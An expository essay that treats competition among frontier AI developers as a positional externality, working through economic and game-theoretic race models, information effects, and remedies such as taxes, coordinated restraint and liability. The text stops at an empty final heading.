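# Racing between AI developers as a positional externality

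## Externalities, relative position and the AI race

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete to release each new generation first. A developer is racing when it works at the speed that is best for itself given what its rivals do, at the expense of safety. When one developer speeds up, it lowers the others' chances of leading and has no reason to count their loss. Economists call this kind of harm a positional externality. The term combines the idea of an externality, such as factory smoke, with that of a positional good, which is worth having mainly because others have less of it.

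### Smoke, and a tax on it

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a decision-maker does not count. A factory owner choosing how much to produce weighs the price of the goods against wages, fuel and machinery, but not the soot on the neighbours' washing. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*, written for the International Monetary Fund, that the factory produces too much because the cost to society is higher than the cost to the owner.

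The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its classic treatment in *The Economics of Welfare*, where he called smoke a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" and cited an attempt to measure it. In 1918 an investigator compared household laundry costs in smoky Manchester with those in clean Harrogate. Working-class families in Manchester spent seven and a half pence a week more on fuel and washing materials, which came to over £290,000 a year for the city.

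Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm an action does to others, now called a Pigouvian tax. Suppose one more ton of output earns a factory owner £10 and its smoke costs the neighbours £15. The owner makes the ton if there is no tax, but would lose £5 on it under a £15 tax and so doesn't make it. The owner would still make a ton that earned £20, and should, since it is worth more than the damage. The tax works the same way whether the factory has a hundred competitors or none.

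In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase also described a solution that doesn't need the state. A landlord can pay the factory owner to burn less coal, and both gain if the payment is less than the rise in rents but more than the lost profit. Helbling writes that such a bargain needs clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and two sides that know the same facts. A few large companies might be able to negotiate with one another at low cost, though a city's households could hardly do so with the owners of all its chimneys.

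### Goods that depend on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch's definition was broad and took in anything that is scarce for physical or social reasons or that loses value through crowding. Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, keeps to the social kind of scarcity and illustrates it with San Gimignano, a medieval Tuscan town where rival families put up about eighty towers to show their power. Only one tower can be the tallest. In Vatiero's notation, the amounts x that different people consume of an ordinary private good add up to the total supply. For a pure positional good they add up to nothing:

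x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 0

When one family rises in standing, the others fall, so the town as a whole pays for eighty towers and gains no standing from them.

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, connected such goods with externalities. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive tailored suits. Looking good at an interview means looking better than the other candidates, so every new suit makes the old ones look worse. If ten equally good candidates want one job, each has a 10% chance. Suppose one of them buys a $1,000 suit, which raises that candidate's chance to 19% and lowers each of the others' to 9%. That drop is the positional externality, the harm done to others when one party's move worsens their relative standing. If the other nine then buy suits too, everyone is back at 10%, and together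 they have spent $10,000.

This happens with suits but not with everything, because people care more about relative position for some goods than for others. Frank illustrates the difference with two imagined choices in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. The second is between four weeks of vacation where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Most people choose the four weeks, even though others get more. Housing is therefore more positional than vacation time.

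Frank argues that arms races arise because relative position matters more for some goods than for others. Someone who gives up a week of vacation to earn money for a bigger house gains rank in housing and loses rank in leisure. If rank mattered equally in both, the loss would exactly offset the gain, and no one would be tempted to make the trade. Because rank matters more in housing, each person has a reason to make it, but when everyone does, no one's rank changes and all end up with too much house and too little time off. Frank makes the same argument about two hostile countries. A country that is less well armed than its enemy can lose its independence, while having fewer consumer goods than the enemy is merely unpleasant, so both countries overspend on weapons.

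People's answers to questions about imaginary worlds are weak evidence of how they really behave. Kashdan and Klein's *Assume the Positional* (2006) lists the claim that leisure is much less positional among the assumptions that Frank's case for taxation needs. The positional-externality argument itself requires only that rank matters more in one domain than in another, which has to be checked for each race.

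### The developers and what they compete for

The AI race has few entrants. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic led in August 2026, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), while SpaceX and Meta were catching up and Google was losing senior researchers. Chinese companies also compete, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the six largest earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

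Leads in AI are short. Epoch AI calculates from its index of model capability that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

The money at stake is large and changing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic started out much smaller than OpenAI but overtook it during that period. By the end of October, Anthropic alone reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion, along with some $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing capacity (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

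Being ahead can also make it easier to stay ahead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, mentions customers who find it costly to switch, and chips, data and researchers that the leader can secure before they run short. It adds that this advantage may turn out to be weak, because a follower can learn from the leader's research and enter the market when demand and regulation are clearer. Some events in 2026 support this doubt. Anthropic came from behind, and Axios reported that low prices were becoming decisive for many users, who do not need the best model. A smaller prize for first place weakens the incentive to race, but a race does not need a finish line or a winner who takes everything. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a perpetual race still have reason to hurry, especially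 when the gap between them is small, as a four-month gap is.

### Speed against safety

Safety work includes testing a system during development, researching how to make it reliable, assessing its likely effects before release, and being willing to delay or drop it if the results are bad. Cutting safety means doing less of this, for example by running fewer tests, giving safety research fewer people and less compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models), or releasing a model before the evaluations are finished. These cuts need not look reckless, since a developer might simply test for four weeks when it would have taken eight without competitors.

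In Frank's terms, speed in the AI race is a positional good, like housing, and safety is a nonpositional one, like vacation time. A month spent on capabilities moves a developer up the ranking and someone else down, while a month spent on testing makes the developer's own model safer by about the same amount whatever its rivals are doing, and does little for its rank. Askell and colleagues argue that when one company shifts effort from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places worsen, which gives the others a reason to make the same shift. If all of them do, the order stays roughly the same and every system is riskier. In the worst case, they continue until winning is barely worth it. Safety work may still contribute to speed; the argument assumes only that it contributes less than the other things a company could spend on.

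The weak point of the comparison is the claim that safety is not positional. If customers picked the model that was safest relative to the others, a developer that skipped tests would lose in the safety ranking what it gained in the other, and Frank's condition for an arms race would fail. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can do this. Passengers cannot judge aviation software, and buyers of AI are no better placed to judge a neural network that its own makers only partly understand. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and the market, which make those companies bear more of the losses their failures cause. The pressure to cut safety therefore depends on institutions as well as on the technology, and it can change.

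A second objection is that competition is supposed to hurt rivals. Pigou addressed a version of this objection. When a manufacturer with a better machine takes business from manufacturers with old ones, buyers gain as much from lower prices as the old producers lose, so nothing needs correcting. Pigou judged advertising between rivals differently. When two firms spend equally to attract each other's customers, they end up where they would have been if neither had spent anything. Pigou compared this spending to national spending on armaments. The proposed remedies were an agreement among competitors not to advertise, such as barristers and doctors already had, or failing that, a tax or a ban.

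AI development partly resembles both cases. A fast developer is like the owner of the better machine insofar as users benefit from getting better models sooner. Speed that comes from skipping tests is closer to the advertising, because once rivals skip tests too, the developer loses the rank it gained. Users still get the model earlier, but it is less safe.

### Two games

Whether developers could stop this by themselves depends on what each would do if it expected the others to hold back. Game theorists describe such situations by their Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. The payoffs below, for the two games that matter here, come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). For a developer, cooperating would mean keeping up its safety work.

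| What the two players do | Payoff to the first player: prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the first player: stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 2 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. A player who refuses gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other refuses. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to refuse and get 2 each, even though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

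The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt deer and one where both hunt hare, because each hunter does best by matching the other's choice. The obstacle to hunting deer is trust that the other hunter will do the same. If a shared deer is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3 and a failed deer hunt 0, a player should hunt deer only if the chance that the other will too is above three in four.

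Repetition can turn the first game into the second. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 60% chance of another, which makes two and a half rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until the other one cheats earn an average of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. A player who cheats such a partner gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 7, so cheating now earns less than cooperating. Mutual cheating remains an equilibrium, because against a player who always cheats, starting out cooperative earns 4 on average and cheating throughout earns 5. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust rather than solving it. Even this depends on there being future rounds, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play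 once.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned for an international way of slowing development, citing "intense competitive pressure", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. But companies' reluctance to slow down alone is equally consistent with a stag hunt. If a developer were certain that the others had slowed, it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement could stop it. In a stag hunt it would slow down too, so credible proof of what the others were doing would be enough.

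A single developer with no competitors would have no rank to defend, but it would probably still take more risk than other people would accept, because a catastrophe it caused would fall mostly on them. This is the hazard externality, the part of the added catastrophe risk that falls on others and that the developer causing it ignores. Competition adds the positional externality, which harms the developers themselves. They are few and have a reason to bargain that harm away, but the public would not be part of the bargain. How much of the danger comes from rivalry over position therefore helps determine whether an agreement between developers could remove most of it, or whether that would take a tax or a legal limit.

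## The 2013 model of a race that erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presents a mathematical model of AI developers who trade safety for speed. The model gives the chance that a race ends in disaster, depending on the number of competitors, how much they mind losing, and what they know about one another. Several later models of AI races build on it.

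### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0, which means no precautions at all, and 1, which means complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' projects have no effect.

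A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

The number µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, capabilities range over ten points, so one point rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that keeps all of them, regardless of either team's skill.

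The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach one gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When no team knows its own strength

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

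Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, so its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s·e, because with probability s the AI works, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε·s·e/µ.

The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams go on cutting as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, and stop where the two are equal:

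s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety even slightly, so every team chooses complete safety. If µ is smaller, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 both start from complete safety. A team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains about 0.0067 and loses 0.005, so both make the cut. The gain shrinks with further cuts because winning is worth less when the AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.75 the gain has fallen to 0.005, which equals the loss, and they stop. The risk of disaster is then 25%, and each team wins half the time, as it would have if neither had cut safety.

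With five teams, the benefit of a cut in safety is still ε·s·e/µ, but each team expects to win only one race in five, so it worries less about causing a disaster if it wins. Safety falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70%.

### When teams know more

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Armstrong and colleagues call this private information. In equilibrium a team's safety is

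s(x) = x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

up to the maximum of 1. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from more speed and a lot to lose from a disaster. A weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker, and it gambles. Because the most capable team still always wins, the risk depends on how capable that team is, which on average is nµ/(n + 1). As long as µ is below e(n − 1) + 1, the risk of disaster is

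1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1))

In the example with two teams, the winner's capability averages 1 and its safety is half of that, so the risk is 50%.

With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities. The top team wins again, but it has to be fast enough that the runner-up does not try to overtake it. If the top team's lead in capability is Δ and its safety level is s, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level at least Δ lower to overtake, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster to stay in front.

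When µ is below e, the risk under public information is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is above e, the risk is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ), because the leader is already completely safe once its lead reaches e, and a larger lead cannot reduce the risk further. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the risk is about 52%.

The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
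|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of knowledge in this model an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something. In the first row, nearly all the harm comes from teams learning their own strength, which doubles the risk. Learning their rivals' strength adds only two points. This limits the result's practical use, since a company that sells its models can hardly avoid knowing its own abilities. The policy question is whether rivals should know about each other, and the answer depends on the other numbers.

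At lower enmity, public information is safer than private information. When teams know each other's capabilities, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader can maintain with a given small lead. When two teams know only their own capabilities, the same change raises their safety by only a third.

When skill matters a great deal, secrecy is safer. With private information, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if all n teams are weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. For two teams at e = 1, raising µ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8% to 2% under private information, but only from 23% to 12% under public information.

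### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

A higher µ makes the race safer in all three cases, because cutting corners then brings less advantage. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, since it depends mostly on the technology. Funders could, however, favour lines of research where rushing brings little advantage.

Lower enmity also makes the race safer in every case, and enmity is easier to influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. The word "enmity" is a little misleading, because the teams need not dislike each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can be high simply because the loser would be much worse off. Even bitter enemies would take few risks to be first to build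 a slightly better tank. For companies, then, enmity depends largely on how much of the market the loser keeps.

Adding teams usually increases risk, and it never reduces risk when there is no information or when information is public. When information is private, adding teams can reduce risk. At e = 0.5, a race between five teams becomes safer than a race between two once µ passes about 3.8, and at µ = 5 the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. This happens because only weak teams are reckless at these settings, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. The effect would be hard to use because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, anyone who split up a team would have to make sure that the parts did not remember each other's capabilities.

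Crowded races are also dangerous in a more recent model, but for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work). When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The 2013 model cannot produce this result because it doesn't let teams stay out of the race and it assigns a disaster a payoff of zero,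 so no team expects winning to harm it.

### What the model leaves out

In the 2013 model, only the order in which the teams finish matters, not when the AI arrives. A team with no rivals would therefore choose complete safety, so the model's assumptions guarantee that all the risk in the table comes from competition. Real developers would want to be early even without rivals, because every month of sales is worth something to them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this impatience from the contest for first place and from the harm a disaster does to others. The 25% in the example is best read as the effect of rivalry on teams that would otherwise take no risk, and it is weak evidence of how dangerous AI development is overall.

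The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. One participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety to make a system that works in the real world at all. The model can accommodate part of this objection. If safety work restores half the speed it takes away, the score becomes c − s/2. Doubling every score to 2c − s does not change who wins, and gives the score in the original model with µ twice as large. In the example with two teams and e = 1, the risk drops from 25% to 0% with no information, from 50% to 15% with private information and from 52% to 30% with public information. The pressure to cut safety is much weaker, but it is certain to disappear only if safety work restores all the speed it takes away.

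The model also simplifies the race by having each team choose its safety level only once. Teams can't observe each other's choices and respond, as they could in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where this made cooperation possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a continuing race in which rivals see a developer's internal capabilities only after a delay.

Finally, the model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. Some of the results do not hold up in models that include luck and mistakes by the losing teams.

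### Luck, and losers who cause disasters

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the 2013 model but limit it to two competitors, which they think of as states, and let chance help pick the winner. If k is a competitor's capability minus its safety, then

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, the outcome is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 88% of the time at m = 20, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to lead to a win.

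Information about a rival now has two opposing effects. Two competitors may learn that they are far apart, which gives the one behind little reason to gamble and the one ahead little reason to hurry. They may also learn that they are close, which leads both to cut safety drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. At these values, the 2013 formulas give about the same risk, 49%, for private and public information. When the simulation included luck, public information was safer up to a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and more dangerous above that.

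The paper's examples come from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. True information might have prevented that race, but it started another when the 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite showed Americans that a close rival had got ahead. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race. These cases illustrate the mechanism, but they are too few and too different from each other to test it.

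It is hard to tell which case frontier AI fits. The gaps between developers are small, so knowing about them is dangerous if the race is decisive. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from far behind, which suggests that an early lead matters less to the outcome than the 2013 model assumes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk, as it would if several developers were running powerful systems at the same time. This raises the risk for two reasons. Each competitor bears less of the consequences of its own safety choice, so it invests less in safety, and some of the risk now comes from the loser, which is often the weaker and more reckless of the two. In the example with two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 and no information, the risk rises from 25% to 62.5% if winner and loser affect safety equally.

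### Warnings that reach rivals

In all these models, what competitors know is fixed in advance. Real developers decide what to reveal, and sometimes have good reasons to reveal things that rivals can use. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped others fix the software, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws.

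Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this dilemma. A laboratory has verified evidence that its AI can do something dangerous. If it publishes a warning, defenders can take precautions, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In Ding's numerical example, the rival loses 6 by speeding up, including the added risk of an accident, and gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced or nothing if it isn't. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60%.

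Of the laboratories with such evidence, 70% are advanced, so if all laboratories with evidence had to publish it, the rival would always speed up. But publishing is voluntary, and advanced laboratories have the most to lose from being chased. In one version of the example, 18% of advanced laboratories publish, compared with 28% of the others. This lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that a publishing laboratory is advanced to exactly 60%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

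Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. This is because the laboratory would keep quiet if it expected the rival's reaction to outweigh the benefit of the precautions. But in the example, a large enough subsidy for warnings makes the rival speed up after every warning, and the risk of an accident ends up higher than if no one could warn.

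Confidential reports to defenders work better than public warnings. In the version of Ding's model where the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings, adding this option lowers that figure to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Advanced laboratories can then report a danger without revealing their progress, and some do.

It is uncertain how strongly real developers react to such signals. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

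### The danger of being slightly behind

The 2013 model predicts that, when information is public, a larger lead makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that this can be wrong when competitors choose when to deploy a technology as well as how.

In the model, two competitors learn about a technology over many periods, moving by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period a competitor can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to cause a disaster until the competitor reaches the third level, where the technology is safe and always works. Waiting to learn more therefore makes the technology safer but gives the other competitor time to win.

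Suppose one competitor is at the second level and the other is at the first. If enmity is moderate, or the technology available at the first level is too crude to win with, the one behind waits. If it catches up, risk rises because both sides then have something worth deploying. If enmity is high and the crude technology has a fair chance of winning, the one behind deploys that technology at once, despite barely understanding it. Had it caught up, it could have deployed something equally powerful with less risk, so in this case a tie is safer than a gap, and the most dangerous competitor is one that is losing but still has a chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people playing a race game.

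In the 2013 model, a runner-up that can see it is beaten cannot win by taking more risk, so the model leaves out a danger that appears in the model of Stafford and colleagues. There, the runner-up can still win by deploying first, and the leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

In the same model, a small improvement in safety can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one calculation with enmity of 0.3 and one side behind, both competitors hold back for now if deploying their most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If safety research brings that risk below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. It falls again only with further improvements. Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so these results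 are best cases. The effect is less likely when enmity is high, because bitter rivals may already be deploying the most dangerous versions, and making those safer then reduces the risk.

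## How racing differs from pollution

Racing, like pollution, adds to a risk that everyone bears, but it also lowers rivals' odds of winning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses these problems under separate headings: companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties, and firms that invest in reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. A remedy for one problem can fail to fix the other, as an example with invented numbers shows.

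### A race between two developers

Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 100. Each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. Each fast developer also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, which would destroy the prize. The table gives the average payoffs.

| | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
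| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only A fast | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Both fast | 40 | 40 | 80 |

When A alone speeds up, the prize survives 90% of the time, so A expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 and B expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. A has gained 22 and B has lost 32.

B's loss has two parts. The new risk takes away a tenth of the 50 that B expected before, which is 5. This is the hazard externality. B's chance of winning also falls by 30 points, and since the prize now survives only nine times in ten, that costs B another 27. This is the positional externality. (Counting the lost odds first would make the parts 30 and 2, but the total is the same.)

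The 27 that B loses goes to A. This is the contest effect, the private gain from taking winning odds from a rival. A also loses 5 to the risk it has created, so its net gain is 22. Because the 27 is a transfer, the two developers together lose only 10, all of it from the added risk.

Developers therefore speed up because of rivalry, but the damage comes from the risk that speed adds. If speed had no effect on the odds of winning, a developer that sped up would expect 45 instead of 50, so neither would do it. If speed added no risk, both would speed up and still expect 50 each, so the race would be harmless.

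With both present, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Once A is fast, B can raise its payoff from 18 to 40 by speeding up too. The developer that speeds up again gains 22 and the other loses 32, so both end up with 40.

### How the victims respond

A factory's smoke harms its many neighbours, most of whom have nothing to do with the business. When one AI developer races, it lowers the odds of winning only for its competitors. A neighbour may be able to reduce the damage by moving upwind and has no reason to build another chimney, but a developer whose odds have fallen has a reason to copy the behaviour that harmed it.

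In the example, speeding up is worth 22 whatever the rival does. Without speeding up, a developer expects 50 against a careful rival but only 18 against a fast one. Since a disaster would destroy everything, a developer facing a fast rival has less to lose and will accept more risk for the same gain. It would accept up to 54 percentage points of added disaster risk to catch up with a fast rival, compared with 37.5 to get ahead of a careful one.

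Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar assumption in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a rival's advance never reduces the percentage by which a firm's own advance raises its profit. They consider the assumption mild, but it need not hold in every race. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a competitor that learns it is far behind may have little reason to gamble. A developer that loses ground is most likely to imitate its rival when the race is close.

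An AI race is more like buying heavy cars, which combines both kinds of harm, than like polluting or buying interview suits. In the 2004 lecture that introduced the suit example, Frank says that the risk of being killed in a collision rises about fivefold if the other vehicle is one of the largest SUVs. The buyer of such an SUV endangers other drivers, as a polluter does, and also gives them a reason to buy heavier cars, which then endanger everyone else.

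### Restraint that costs no one their place

A factory owner who installs a filter has to pay for it, even if every other owner installs one too. A rule that requires filters may benefit the neighbours enough to justify its cost, but the owners have little to gain from it.

Developers in the example gain from a limit on speed that binds them all. A developer loses 22 by being careful while the other is fast, but if a rule makes both careful, each keeps a 50% chance of winning and its payoff rises from 40 to 50. Frank points out in *Why Libertarians Should Support Many Forms of Government Intervention* that motor racing associations limit engine size without protest from their members, who would otherwise have to spend more on engines just to keep up.

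Some developers have expressed the same preference. Fudenberg and Koh cite a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't bind either company, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

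*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also argues that a coordinated slowdown would preserve competitors' relative positions, but that depends on how the rule slows them. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer's odds of beating a rival depend on how many months earlier it reaches a given level of capability, and a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5. A rule that delayed everyone's arrival by a month would leave the odds unchanged. A rule that halved everyone's speed would stretch a three-month lead to about six months, which would raise the leader's chance of beating a single rival from 56% to 61%. A rule that stopped everyone at the same level of capability would let the leader's rivals catch up. Developers who all want to slow down could therefore still disagree about how to do it.

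The restraint must also bind every serious competitor, because a developer that is outside the rule or secretly breaks it gains on those that comply.

### What a tax has to cover

A regulator who thought of racing as a form of pollution would tax the disaster risk. Suppose each fast developer pays a tax of 10, equal to the whole expected damage to the prize. This is more than a tax on the hazard externality alone, since only 5 of that damage falls on the rival. After paying the tax, a developer still gains 12 by speeding up, whatever the other does, so the race continues.

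A Pigouvian tax equal to the full harm to the rival would be 32. A developer that sped up would then be 10 worse off, which equals the two developers' combined loss, so both would stay careful.

The tax covers the transfer between the two developers, even though it is no loss to them as a whole, because the transfer is part of the fast developer's gain. In the earlier example, the £10 the factory owner earned from another ton of output was a real benefit to set against the smoke. Developer A gains 22 only because it takes 27 from B, and unless the tax cancels that 27, A will treat it as if it were newly created value.

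Any tax above 22 would stop this race, but a tax of 32 would still let A speed up when doing so benefits the pair overall. If speeding up earned A another 12 without taking anything from B, the pair would gain 2 overall, and A would pay the tax and go ahead. A rule requiring both to be careful would prevent A from speeding up even in that case.

The rule has the advantage that nobody needs to set a price. To set the tax at 32, a regulator would have to know what the prize is worth and how strongly the odds of winning depend on speed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax set below the external cost leaves part of the harm unpriced. If a tax on smoke is too low, it still stops the least profitable output. In the racing example, a tax below 22 achieves nothing, though real developers can choose among many speeds and might slow down slightly.

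Another way to stop the race is to make winning less valuable. If the loser were guaranteed about 41 of the 100, speeding up would no longer pay. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies this remedy along with liability for unsafe AI. In Tan's model, two players decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. It is worth V and works with probability π. If it fails, both players lose D. The leader pays a cost I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the value. The leader and the follower do equally well when

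(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term with D is the same on both sides and cancels out, so a worse disaster doesn't make either player more willing to wait. This result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy something just as dangerous. But in the two-developer example, holding back reduces the risk by 10 points, so the size of the disaster matters. If the disaster lowered each developer's payoff by a further 220 or more, neither would speed up. How much a frightening risk restrains real developers therefore depends partly on whether they think holding back would make the world safer or just let someone else take the same risk.

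Liability works in Tan's model because only the leader pays it. Since no one could collect after a catastrophe, the leader would put up money in advance and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The sum must be 2D, the combined loss to both players, to make the leader as cautious as their joint interest requires. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but suggests that smaller sums would still help. Liability doesn't reduce the prize for winning, so Tan would combine it with an agreement to share the gains. If the players split them equally, neither gains by deploying first.

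### Losses to outsiders

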